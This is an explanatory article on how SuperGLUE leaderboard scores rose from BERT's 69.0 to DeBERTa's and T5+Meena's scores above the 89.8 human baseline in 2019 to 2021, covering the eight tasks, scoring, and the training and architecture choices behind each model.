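# The SuperGLUE leaderboard from BERT to DeBERTa and T5+Meena, 2019 to 2021

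## What did SuperGLUE measure, and where did BERT start?

SuperGLUE is a set of eight tests of English language understanding for computer systems, with a public leaderboard. Researchers at New York University, Facebook AI, the University of Washington and DeepMind released it in 2019. Each system on the leaderboard has a single score between 0 and 100. BERT, the Google language model used as the baseline, scored 69.0, and the benchmark's creators put human performance at 89.8. About twenty months later, in January 2021, two systems were above the human score, Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3 and Google's T5+Meena at 90.2. These are older systems, and their scores don't show what current AI can do.

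### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model like BERT is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the output moves closer to the right answer. For most language tasks, this requires examples that people have labelled with the correct answer, which are more expensive to obtain than plain text. BERT was one of several models from 2018 that trained first on plain text and then on labelled examples.

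*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two training steps, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model trains on a large body of unlabelled text before it is trained on any specific task. In fine-tuning, training continues on labelled examples of one task, and all the parameters may still change. For any result in the paper, fine-tuning the same pretrained model took at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors.

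BERT was pretrained mainly through masked language modelling, in which the model predicts words that have been hidden from a text. The training program picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. It replaced 80% of these with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. This mixture was meant to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning, where the blank marker never appears. In a second exercise, the model received two passages and predicted whether the second actually followed the first, which it did half the time. The training text came to 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

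BERT was a Transformer, a network of stacked layers. Within each layer, self-attention recalculates the representation of every token by mixing in information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the text. "Board" therefore gets one representation in a phrase about lodging and another in a sentence about carpentry. A token in BERT could draw on the tokens on both sides of it, whereas a token in OpenAI's earlier GPT model could draw only on those to its left. This made the hidden-word exercise necessary, because in ordinary next-word prediction a network that looks both ways would have access to the word it was supposed to predict. The larger version, BERT-large, had 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

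### How GLUE ran out of room

SuperGLUE's predecessor was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. Some tasks had hundreds of thousands of training examples, while others had very few. The researchers hoped that a system could do well across the whole set only by carrying general knowledge of English from one task to another.

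The best average score on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in late May 2019, according to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). The same paper estimated human performance at 87.1, based on the majority answer of five crowdworkers who had received short instructions and 20 practice examples per task. By early July, a successor to BERT called XLNet had reached 88.4, as *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported. That was 1.3 points above the human estimate, so GLUE was of little use for measuring further progress towards human performance.

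Machines had not caught up with people in any broad sense. GLUE also included a hand-built diagnostic set of sentence pairs that tests negation, quantifiers, world knowledge and other features. On its correlation measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformed guessing, people averaged 0.80 and the GLUE systems only 0.42. BERT also depended heavily on large training sets. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it on no more than 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5, whereas their crowdworkers had managed with 20 examples. They suggested that later benchmarks should focus on learning from small training sets, and SuperGLUE largely did.

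The creators put out an open call and received about 30 proposals. They ran a BERT baseline and a human baseline on those that passed licensing and format checks, then dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. One dropped task was PAWS, which tests whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. BERT scored 91.9% on it and their human annotators 84%. In the talk *Task-Independent Language Understanding*, Bowman (2019), one of the creators, described the selected tasks as "easy for humans and hard for BERT". Because the creators chose tasks with this gap between BERT and people, its size on SuperGLUE is a fair measure of how much room for improvement the benchmark had, but a poor estimate of how far BERT trailed people on English in general.

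### The eight tasks

Two of the eight tasks, RTE and WSC, came from GLUE, with WSC in a new format. The last column gives BERT's score on each task, averaged where a task has two metrics.

| Task | What is asked | Metric | Training examples | Test examples | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a short passage | Accuracy | 9,427 | 3,245 | 77.4 |
| CB | Does a text commit its author to a clause inside it: yes, no or unknown? | Accuracy and F1 | 250 | 250 | 79.65 |
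| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third? | Accuracy | 400 | 500 | 70.6 |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer to a question about a paragraph true or false | F1 and exact match | 5,100 | 1,800 | 47.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in the name missing from a statement about a news article | F1 and exact match | 101,000 | 10,000 | 71.65 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | Accuracy | 2,500 | 300 | 71.6 |
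| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | Accuracy | 6,000 | 1,400 | 69.5 |
| WSC | Does a given pronoun refer to a given noun phrase? | Accuracy | 554 | 146 | 64.3 |

The RTE test figure is probably a misprint. The task reuses GLUE's data unchanged, and the GLUE paper lists 3,000 test examples for it.

Most of the questions look easy to a fluent reader. A COPA item gives the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and two possible causes, that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. A WiC item pairs "Room and board" with a sentence about a man nailing boards across windows, and the system must recognize that "board" has a different sense in each. In one WSC item, Mark has told Pete many lies about himself, Pete has put them in a book, and "he" should have been more truthful. The system must say whether "he" is Pete. Grammar allows that reading, and ruling it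 out requires understanding that Mark told the lies.

Three of SuperGLUE's training sets are tiny, with 250 examples for CB, 400 for COPA and 554 for WSC. GLUE's largest task had 393,000. A model cannot learn English, or much about causes and motives, from 250 examples, so it must learn most of what it needs before fine-tuning.

### How the score works

The SuperGLUE score is the plain average of the eight task scores. Where a task has two metrics, these are averaged first. For BERT the sum runs, in the order of the table:

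BERT started with a SuperGLUE score of 69.0, the rounded average of its eight task scores: (77.4 + 79.65 + 70.6 + 47.0 + 71.65 + 71.6 + 69.5 + 64.3) / 8 = 551.7 / 8 = 68.96.

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall R is the share of the right answers that the system gave. Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer, or the whole set of answers to a question, is right.

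BERT's MultiRC score was low because of exact match, which gives credit for a question only if every answer is marked correctly. One question asks whether a girl's sick friend recovered and lists five candidate answers, three of them true. A system that marks four of the five correctly scores zero on that question. BERT scored 70.0 on F1 and 24.0 on exact match, for an average of 47.0. Wang and colleagues thought the exact-match score was probably low because their set-up judged each answer separately, without taking the others into account.

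SuperGLUE's creators weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. In an early version of the paper, they added that giving data-rich tasks more weight would draw effort towards problems that existing methods already handled fairly well. Equal weighting gives small test sets a lot of influence. One WSC question is worth about 0.09 points of the overall score, roughly seventy times as much as one ReCoRD question. A program that always gives the most frequent answer scores about 47, so the scale does not start at zero in practice.

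### The leaderboard's rules

Teams received the test questions without the answers, ran their systems, and uploaded the predictions to a website that scored them. Each user could submit at most twice a day and six times a month, which made it hard to find the hidden answers by trial and error. Results stayed private unless the team published them, which required a short description of the system or a link to a paper.

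SuperGLUE's rules allowed any system that could produce predictions, whether it used one model for every task or a different one for each. Teams could train on any outside data, public or private, but for the eight tasks themselves they had to use the versions that SuperGLUE distributed. They could not use the unlabelled test questions to develop a system, and the system could not share information between test examples. The rules did not limit the size of a model or the amount of text it trained on. Two leaderboard entries could therefore differ in design, data and computing power all at once, and readers cannot tell from the ranking alone which of these made the difference.

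### The BERT and BERT++ baselines

For the first baseline, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT-large for each task, so nothing learned on one task could help on another. They trained each copy for at most ten passes through the training data and kept the additions to BERT as simple as possible. For sentence-pair tasks, they joined the two sentences into one input and put a small classifier on top of BERT's output. For COPA, the model scored each alternative and chose the one with the higher score.

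The second baseline, BERT++, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model was trained on a large labelled task resembling the target. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) had proposed this method in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, where it raised BERT's accuracy on RTE in GLUE from 70.1 to 80.1. The intermediate task was in most cases MultiNLI, a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. CB is nearly the same task, but has only 250 examples. For COPA the intermediate task was SWAG, in which the system picks the most plausible continuation of a described situation.

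BERT++ scored 71.5, 2.5 points more than plain BERT. The whole gain came from BoolQ, CB, COPA and RTE, because the creators reused the plain BERT results for the other four tasks. On the development sets, labelled examples used to check a system before submission, the extra training stage raised COPA from 69 to 78 and RTE from 75.8 to 82.3. However, Bowman reported that in later experiments most intermediate tasks made performance worse, and that MultiNLI was among the few that helped consistently.

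### Why BERT failed on pronouns

On WSC, BERT scored 64.3, about one question out of 146 below the 65.1 that a program gets by answering "no" every time. The task is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses sentences written by hand so that simple word statistics would not give away the answer. GLUE also included a version of the task, and for most of GLUE's first year no system on its leaderboard did better on it than always giving the most common answer.

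Part of the problem was how the baseline framed the task. It fed BERT's representations of the pronoun and the noun phrase to a new yes-or-no classifier, which was trained from scratch on 554 examples. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, tried six ways of framing the same task, with 60 training runs for each. The most successful replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities the model gave to each noun phrase in the sentence as a filler. This is almost the same as the task BERT was pretrained on, and it raised BERT's accuracy on the validation examples by 10.5 points over the original set-up.

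So the 64.3 understates how well the pretrained model could handle pronouns, though it is hard to say by how much. Some of the improvement, about 6 points for BERT in the better runs, came just from letting the model compare candidates and choose the best. Liu and colleagues considered such gains irrelevant to the task's purpose, since a system can get them by elimination without reasoning any better.

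### The distance to the human score

BERT scored 20.8 points below the human baseline of 89.8, which rests mostly on crowdworkers' answers, and BERT++ scored 18.3 points below it. The gap of "nearly 20 points" in the SuperGLUE paper refers to BERT++. Facebook AI's launch announcement of 14 August 2019, *New advances in natural language processing to better connect people*, illustrated the gap with COPA, where it gave scores of 100% for people and 74% for BERT. The 74% is the rounded score for BERT++; plain BERT scored 70.6%.

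People also scored 100% on WSC. All tasks count equally, so BERT's deficits on WSC and COPA (35.7 and 29.4 points) accounted for 8.1 points of its overall 20.8-point gap to the human score, or nearly two-fifths. Those two tasks had 954 training examples combined.

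## How did RoBERTa and T5 close most of the gap in 2019?

By October 2019, the gap to the human baseline had shrunk from BERT's 20.8 points to 0.9. Facebook AI's RoBERTa scored 84.6, and then Google's T5 scored 88.9. RoBERTa had almost the same design as BERT but was trained much more. T5 was about thirty times BERT's size, and it generated its answers as text instead of choosing a label.

### RoBERTa's changes to BERT's recipe

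*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott et al., 2019) replicated BERT to find out which training choices mattered, and concluded that BERT had received far too little training. The RoBERTa model kept BERT-large's 24 layers and its masked language modelling.

RoBERTa's biggest change from BERT was the amount of training. A batch is the group of text sequences a model processes before each update to its parameters. BERT's batches held 256 sequences and RoBERTa's held 8,000. RoBERTa trained on 500,000 batches, half as many as BERT, so it processed about 16 times as many sequences. The training text grew from 16 to 160 gigabytes. Most of the new text came from 63 million news articles and from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. Another 31 gigabytes came from Stories, a collection of web text selected because it resembled Winograd sentences, the kind that WSC uses.

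The team also dropped BERT's second exercise, in which the model predicted whether one passage followed another. In tests, a smaller BERT trained on continuous text without this exercise did as well or slightly better on most tasks. BERT's creators had found that results got worse without it. Liu, Ott and colleagues suggested that the earlier test might have removed the exercise but kept feeding the model pairs of passages.

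The RoBERTa paper has no SuperGLUE results, but it breaks down the improvement on MultiNLI, the large collection of sentence pairs that BERT++ used. BERT-large scored 86.6, while RoBERTa scored 89.0 with roughly the same text as BERT, 89.3 with additional text, and 90.2 after five times as many training steps. Two-thirds of the gain came before the team added any text. But that first version processed about three times as many sequences as BERT, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its gain came from better training choices and how much from more training.

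### How RoBERTa handled WSC

The BERT baseline had judged one noun phrase at a time, with a new classifier. RoBERTa's team instead adapted a method from Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which reuses what the model learned in pretraining. For the sentence "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", it works as follows:

1. A program replaces "he" with a blank and lists the noun phrases that could fill it, Jim and Kevin.
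2. The model computes a probability for each candidate. If a phrase has several tokens, the program takes the geometric mean of their probabilities.
3. Fine-tuning minimizes −log[P(right phrase) / sum of P over all candidates], which pushes the right phrase's share of the total towards 1.
4. At test time, the system answers "yes" if the phrase in the question has the highest probability of all the candidates.

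Step 3 requires the right phrase, which a training example with the answer "no" doesn't provide, so the team had to discard those examples. They made up more than half of a tiny training set. Results also varied a lot between runs. The team's instructions, reproduced in Hugging Face's *RoBERTa (large) fine-tuned on Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) data*, describe about 100 runs with different settings and random starting points. The team combined the best seven into an ensemble for the leaderboard.

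It is uncertain how much of the jump on WSC came from the new framing. Liu, Huang and colleagues also ran their BERT experiments from the previous section with RoBERTa. Replacing the baseline's framing with the fill-in-the-blank version raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the validation examples by 21.1 points, twice the gain for BERT. On the test set, where they combined the best five runs for each framing, the new framing scored 86 and the baseline's scored 80. They trusted the validation results more, because 6 points on the test set is only about nine questions. The new framing seems to have made good runs much more common, but a team that did many runs could get fairly close without it.

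The 89.0 may also have been somewhat lucky. *WinoGrande* (2019), a paper about a larger collection of pronoun problems, reports 85.6 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on that collection and then on WSC.

### Where the 15.6 points came from

The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020), lists RoBERTa's task scores as the previous best results. The last column gives T5's scores as of October 2019.

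| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's gain over BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 87.1 | +9.7 | 91.0 |
| CB | 79.65 | 92.85 | +13.2 | 94.7 |
| COPA | 70.6 | 90.6 | +20.0 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC | 47.0 | 68.45 | +21.5 | 75.25 |
| ReCoRD | 71.65 | 90.3 | +18.7 | 92.9 |
| RTE | 71.6 | 88.2 | +16.6 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 69.9 | +0.4 | 76.1 |
| WSC | 64.3 | 89.0 | +24.7 | 93.8 |
| SuperGLUE score | 69.0 | 84.6 | +15.6 | 88.9 |

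WSC, MultiRC, COPA and ReCoRD account for about two-thirds of the gain. Exact match on MultiRC more than doubled, from 24.0 to 52.5. WiC changed by only 0.4 points, or about six questions out of 1,400.

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the WSC framing. If the framing raised the WSC score by 21.1 points, it added 2.6 points to the SuperGLUE score, and if it raised the WSC score by 6 points, it added less than 1. Liu, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a similar effect on the other tasks.

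RoBERTa had other advantages over the baseline. Its RTE score of 88.2 is identical to its RTE score on GLUE, which uses the same data, so the team probably submitted the same predictions. For GLUE, they had first trained the model on MultiNLI, as in BERT++, and combined five to seven models per task. Combining models may not have helped much. When Raffel and colleagues combined four separately trained models, the SuperGLUE validation average rose only from 71.4 to 71.7, which is within the normal variation between runs.

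### T5: text in, text out

T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer) handles every task the same way, by reading one piece of text and writing another. A short prefix in the input names the task. For a task with fixed labels, the model writes the label as a word, such as "entailment" when one sentence follows from another. Output that matches none of the labels counts as wrong, although Raffel and colleagues never saw a trained model produce any.

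For WSC, the model had to write the noun phrase that a pronoun refers to. For the input "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", with asterisks around "they", the correct output is "The city councilmen". A program then compared the output with the phrase in the WSC question and recorded "true" if all the words of one appeared in the other. T5's team, like RoBERTa's, could train only on the examples with a positive answer. To compensate, they added about 1,000 examples from another pronoun dataset, which SuperGLUE's rules allowed.

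BERT could label a text or mark part of it but could not generate new text, so T5 used two stacks of Transformer layers. The first, the encoder, processes the input using context from both sides of each token, as BERT does. The second, the decoder, generates text one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens generated so far.

Pretraining had the same text-to-text form. In span corruption, a program removes 15% of the tokens, in stretches that average three tokens, and puts a numbered marker in each gap. The model then writes only the missing pieces. In the paper's example, the program removes "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", and the model must write "for inviting" for the first gap and "last" for the second. This is close to BERT's masked language modelling. Raffel and colleagues found that most exercises of this type worked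 about equally well, and they preferred this one partly because short outputs need less computing.

The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team took the pages from April 2019 and removed duplicates, text that wasn't in English, and lines that didn't end in punctuation. They also discarded any page containing curly brackets, which are common in code and rare in ordinary writing. The result was C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, with about 750 gigabytes of text.

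The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters and processed about 1 trillion tokens in pretraining. The T5 paper estimates that this was about seven times as many tokens as BERT processed (137 billion) but less than half as many as RoBERTa (2.2 trillion), so T5's lead over RoBERTa can't come from pretraining on more tokens. T5's pretraining dataset, C4, was large enough to train on without repeating text, whereas RoBERTa went over its smaller collection many times.

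T5's pretraining mixture also included labelled examples from the benchmark tasks. In the team's smaller-scale tests, including them made almost no difference to the final SuperGLUE score. Ordinary pretraining made a large difference, raising a 220-million-parameter model's score on the validation examples from 53.0 to 71.4.

### T5 at five sizes

Raffel and colleagues trained T5 at five sizes and submitted each to SuperGLUE.

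| Version | Parameters | SuperGLUE score | COPA | WiC | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 63.3 | 46.0 | 66.9 | 70.5 |
| Base | 220 million | 76.2 | 71.2 | 68.3 | 80.8 |
| Large | 770 million | 82.3 | 83.4 | 69.3 | 86.3 |
| 3B | 2.8 billion | 86.4 | 92.0 | 72.1 | 90.4 |
| 11B | 11 billion | 88.9 | 94.8 | 76.1 | 93.8 |

Each T5 version is 3.5 to 4 times as large as the one before, and the gains shrink from 12.9 points to 6.1, 4.1 and 2.5. T5-Large scored 2.3 points less than RoBERTa with twice as many parameters. The text-to-text method did not beat RoBERTa's approach at a similar size, and only the two largest T5 versions scored higher than RoBERTa.

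T5-Small beat BERT-large by 6 points on WSC, though it had less than a fifth as many parameters and a lower overall score. T5-Small had more pretraining and extra pronoun examples, but the result fits the evidence that the baseline's framing of the task had held BERT back. WiC scores improved very little until T5 had billions of parameters.

The team also tested ways to use four times as much computing on the 220-million-parameter model. Training for four times as many steps raised its SuperGLUE validation score from 71.4 to 74.7. Making the model four times larger instead raised the score to 78.0.

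### Why T5 has two scores

T5's score appears as 88.9 in some places and 89.3 in others. In the first version of the paper, from October 2019, the task scores average 88.88, which matches the 88.9 in the text. The current version, from 2020, has higher scores on several tasks, which raise the average to about 89.25, but it still lists the overall score as 88.9, apparently because nobody updated it.

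OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020), lists 89.0 as the best fine-tuned result. The task scores it gives for that result match T5's original ones, except for slightly higher figures on CB. The 89.3 appears in a leaderboard chart in *DeBERTa*, a set of Microsoft slides by He, Liu and colleagues with results dated 6 January 2021. The 89.3 therefore most likely dates from 2020, and 88.9 is the right score for T5 in 2019.

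### NEZHA-Plus, RoBERTa-mtl-adv and GPT-3

In the same chart, NEZHA-Plus from Huawei (86.7) and RoBERTa-mtl-adv from the Chinese company Zhuiyi (85.7) score between RoBERTa and T5. They probably came after T5, since the T5 paper gives RoBERTa's 84.6 as the previous best. *NEZHA* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2019) had described a version of BERT for Chinese that encodes word positions differently, and NEZHA-Plus presumably built on it. The name RoBERTa-mtl-adv suggests a RoBERTa with multi-task training (on several tasks at once) and adversarial training (on slightly altered inputs).

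GPT-3 took a different approach. It had 175 billion parameters, 16 times as many as T5, and OpenAI did not fine-tune it for SuperGLUE. For each question, the input contained 32 solved examples of the task, and the model continued the text with an answer. Its parameters stayed the same throughout. This few-shot method scored 71.8, which is 2.8 points above fine-tuned BERT and far below T5. (The Microsoft chart has 71.3.)

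GPT-3's results were uneven. It scored 92.0 on COPA and about 90.7 on ReCoRD, close to T5 on both, but 49.4 on WiC, no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers tried several wordings for WiC without success. They noted that GPT-3 also did relatively poorly on RTE and CB, which, like WiC, require comparing two pieces of text.

Later work suggests how much fine-tuning raised DeBERTa's scores. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa without fine-tuning, giving it one solved example per task. It averaged 68.4, against 68.9 for GPT-3 under the same conditions. Fine-tuned DeBERTa scored more than 20 points higher. GPT-3's leaderboard position is therefore a poor guide to what a fine-tuned model of its size could have scored.

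### The last point before the human baseline

In February 2020, Roberts and Raffel described T5's SuperGLUE result as "near-human" in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*. T5 was then 0.9 points below the human baseline, and its later score of 89.3 reduced the gap to 0.5.

T5's largest known shortfalls were on COPA and WSC, where people scored 100%. T5 got 26 of the 500 COPA questions and 9 of the 146 WSC questions wrong. Together these errors lowered its SuperGLUE score by 1.4 points, more than its gap to the human baseline. T5 made up part of this by scoring above the human level on MultiRC and ReCoRD. Seven more correct answers on WSC would have put T5's later score above the human baseline.

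## How did DeBERTa and T5+Meena pass the human score in January 2021?

Microsoft and Google reported passing the human baseline of 89.8 within days of each other. According to the DeBERTa paper by He and colleagues at Microsoft, a single DeBERTa model was the first to pass it, scoring 89.9 on 29 December 2020. Google's T5+Meena reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021, and a DeBERTa ensemble took first place with 90.3 on 6 January. DeBERTa was a redesigned BERT with 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as T5. T5+Meena combined T5 with a Google chatbot, but Google did not explain how at the time.

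### Which team was first?

The press disagreed about which system passed the human score first. Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* (2021) credited Microsoft because the single DeBERTa model scored 89.9. Windows Central's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* credited Google because it compared only each company's best score, and T5+Meena's 90.2 came a day before DeBERTa's 90.3. VentureBeat named both systems as the first.

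The leaderboard's rules probably added to the confusion. Results stayed private until a team published them, so a team could know it had passed the human score days before anyone else knew. The 29 December date may be when Microsoft received its score. Synced reported on 6 January that the result had come that week, and Microsoft (2021) announced both DeBERTa scores in a blog post that morning.

*Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system, probably T5+Meena, and calls its method the "first to surpass human performance as of Dec 20, 2020". If it was T5+Meena, Google passed the human score nine days before DeBERTa. Both December dates come from the teams themselves. In their conference slides, He and colleagues made the narrower claim that DeBERTa was the first single model to pass. That claim is also uncertain, because the Google paper lists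 its own system among single models.

### Disentangled attention

DeBERTa stands for "decoding-enhanced BERT with disentangled attention". Microsoft researchers Pengcheng He, Xiaodong Liu, Jianfeng Gao and Weizhu Chen introduced it in June 2020 and later built the larger version that passed the human score. They kept BERT's masked language modelling and fine-tuning, and mainly changed how the model represents word order.

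Self-attention has no built-in information about word order. BERT supplies it by adding two vectors (lists of numbers) for each token, one for its content and one for its position in the text, so the same word has a different input vector in each position. The slides illustrate this with "Deep learning is an important area of artificial intelligence" and "An important area of artificial intelligence is deep learning". "Deep" comes right before "learning" in both sentences, but each word's input vector in the first sentence differs from its input vector in the second.

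DeBERTa keeps content and position in separate vectors, and its position vectors represent the distance between two tokens. In ordinary self-attention, the network computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The product of token i's query and token j's key determines how much information token i takes from token j. DeBERTa adds up three such products:

A(i, j) = Qᶜ(i)·Kᶜ(j) + Qᶜ(i)·Kʳ(δ(i, j)) + Kᶜ(j)·Qʳ(δ(j, i))

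Qᶜ and Kᶜ are queries and keys computed from content, Qʳ and Kʳ are computed from the position vectors, and δ is the relative distance. If token i is "deep" and token j is "learning", right after it, the terms work as follows:

- **Content-to-content** depends on the two words alone, wherever they stand.
- **Content-to-position** depends on the word "deep" and the distance, and is the same for any word that comes right after "deep".
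- **Position-to-content** depends on the word "learning" and the distance, and is the same for any word that comes right before "learning".

Together, the terms allow a strong link between "deep" and "learning" when the words are adjacent and a weak one when they are in different sentences. Multiplying out the vectors also gives a position-to-position term, but the team dropped it because it added little once positions were relative. Earlier systems with relative positions had in effect used only the content-to-content and content-to-position terms, so DeBERTa's new term was position-to-content.

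The model does not distinguish between very long distances. It computes δ(i, j) as i − j + k and clips the result to the range from 0 to 2k − 1. He and colleagues set k to 512, which gives 1,024 possible values. Tokens 600 and 900 places back therefore get the same position vector. All layers share these vectors.

Finally, the model divides each score by √(3d), where d is the length of the vectors, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Ordinary self-attention divides by √d. The 3 is there because each score is the sum of three terms. If the terms vary independently and by similar amounts, their sum has a spread √3 times that of one term. The team considered this scaling important for stable training, especially in large models. The two extra terms increase computation by about 30% compared with BERT or RoBERTa.

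### The enhanced mask decoder

Relative distances don't show where a word stands in the whole text. Pengcheng He and colleagues use the sentence "a new store opened beside the new mall", with "store" and "mall" hidden. Both gaps come right after "new", but "store" is the subject of the sentence and "mall" is not. They argue that the model needs absolute positions to tell the two apart. This claim is somewhat overstated, because "opened" comes right after the first gap and four places before the second, so relative distances also distinguish them.

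BERT adds absolute positions at the input, while DeBERTa adds them only after its main layers, just before it predicts the hidden tokens. The component that does this is called the enhanced mask decoder. The positions enter through the queries of the decoder's attention, so they don't directly change the representation of content. In pretraining, the decoder processes only the hidden tokens, so it increases computation by just 2% to 3%.

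The team suspected that adding absolute positions early, as BERT does, makes it harder for a model to learn from relative ones. They wrote that adding them late worked much better, but one of their direct comparisons shows only a small difference. They trained two otherwise similar models to predict Wikipedia text, and the one with late positions had a perplexity of 19.9, compared with 20.0 for the one with early positions. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

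### Scale-invariant fine-tuning

The third technique, scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT), changes how the model trains on a task's labelled examples. It is a form of virtual adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input by slightly altering examples and penalizing the model if its output probabilities change.

The program cannot alter a word by a tiny amount, so it alters the vectors that represent words. These vectors differ in size from word to word, and more so in larger models. The same alteration can therefore be negligible for one word and large for another, which makes training unstable. SiFT first normalizes the vectors to a common scale and then alters them.

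Pengcheng He and colleagues found that the normalization in SiFT improved performance considerably, and more so in larger DeBERTa models. They left a full study of the method for later.

### Testing the parts on a small model

To measure how much each part of the architecture contributed, the team trained small, 12-layer versions of DeBERTa with one or two parts removed. Each trained for a week on Wikipedia and books. The team trained a RoBERTa model of the same size in the same way. The clearest differences were on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students.

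| Version | RACE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full DeBERTa | 71.7 | 86.3 |
| Without the enhanced mask decoder | 70.3 | 86.1 |
| Without content-to-position | 69.3 | 85.9 |
| Without position-to-content | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| Without the decoder and content-to-position | 68.1 | 85.8 |
| Without the decoder and position-to-content | 68.5 | 85.8 |
| RoBERTa, trained by the DeBERTa team | 66.8 | 84.9 |

Each part helped on RACE, and the effects nearly add up. Removing the decoder lowered the score by 1.4 points, removing content-to-position lowered it by 2.4, and removing both lowered it by 3.6. (The paper's labels for the two position terms don't match its formula, so the 69.3 and 69.6 may be swapped.) On MNLI, the whole architecture gained only 1.4 points over RoBERTa, and no single part contributed more than 0.4. The benefit therefore depends a lot on the task, and RACE may be especially favourable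 because of its long passages.

A 24-layer version of DeBERTa kept its advantage over RoBERTa, although it trained on half as much text and processed half as many sequences. It scored 91.1 on MNLI against RoBERTa's 90.2, and 86.8 on RACE against 83.2. About half a point of the RACE gain came from using longer inputs.

### The 1.5-billion-parameter version

For SuperGLUE, the team built a DeBERTa with 48 layers and about four times as many parameters as RoBERTa. Training took 30 days on 16 machines with 16 GPUs each. The team increased the training text from 78 to 160 gigabytes, about as much as RoBERTa had, but the model still processed only half as many sequences as RoBERTa.

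The team made three other changes and tested them on the small model, adding one at a time:

- **Shared projections.** The model uses the same parameters to compute queries and keys from content and from position. This cut the small model from 134 to 120 million parameters and left its results almost unchanged.
- **An added convolution.** A convolution layer, which combines neighbouring tokens, runs alongside the first Transformer layer. It gave small gains on some measures.
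- **A larger vocabulary.** The team built a new vocabulary of 128,000 tokens from the training text. This raised MNLI from 86.3 to 86.7, but it also added 68 million parameters.

### What produced the 89.9?

Single-model DeBERTa scored 5.3 points higher than RoBERTa on SuperGLUE. The two models differ in architecture, size, vocabulary and fine-tuning method, and He and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences on SuperGLUE. They published no SuperGLUE score for the 24-layer DeBERTa, the larger DeBERTa without SiFT, or a RoBERTa of the same size.

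The best available evidence comes from GLUE. On its development sets, the average rose from 90.0 for the 24-layer DeBERTa to 91.2 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and to 91.9 with SiFT. GLUE includes RTE, which SuperGLUE reuses, so the steps on that task are especially relevant:

| Model | RTE, development set |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 24 layers | 86.6 |
| DeBERTa, 24 layers | 88.3 |
| DeBERTa, 1.5 billion parameters | 93.9 |
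| DeBERTa, 1.5 billion parameters, with SiFT | 96.5 |

Moving to the larger model raised the RTE score by 5.6 points, more than twice the gain from SiFT and more than three times the gain from the new architecture. The larger model was also trained on more text and included the three changes above, so size may not explain all of the gain. RTE's development set has only about 276 questions, so SiFT's 2.6 points amount to about seven more correct answers. The larger model with SiFT scored 93.2 on RTE in the SuperGLUE test set, well below its 96.5 on the development set.

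Pengcheng He and colleagues attributed DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result to the model's larger size. But size can't be the whole explanation, since DeBERTa scored 3.5 points more than the 86.4 that the 2.8-billion-parameter version of T5 got in 2019, with about half as many parameters. DeBERTa's architecture probably increased the benefit of a larger model, but it is hard to say by how much without a comparison on SuperGLUE.

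### From 89.9 to 90.3

The DeBERTa ensemble scored 0.4 points more than the single model. The table compares both with T5's later score and T5+Meena.

| Task | T5 | DeBERTa, single | DeBERTa, ensemble | T5+Meena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| CB | 95.35 | 96.05 | 96.65 | 96.7 |
| COPA | 94.8 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| MultiRC | 75.7 | 75.95 | 75.95 | 75.65 |
| ReCoRD | 93.75 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.85 |
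| RTE | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| WiC | 76.9 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| WSC | 93.8 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
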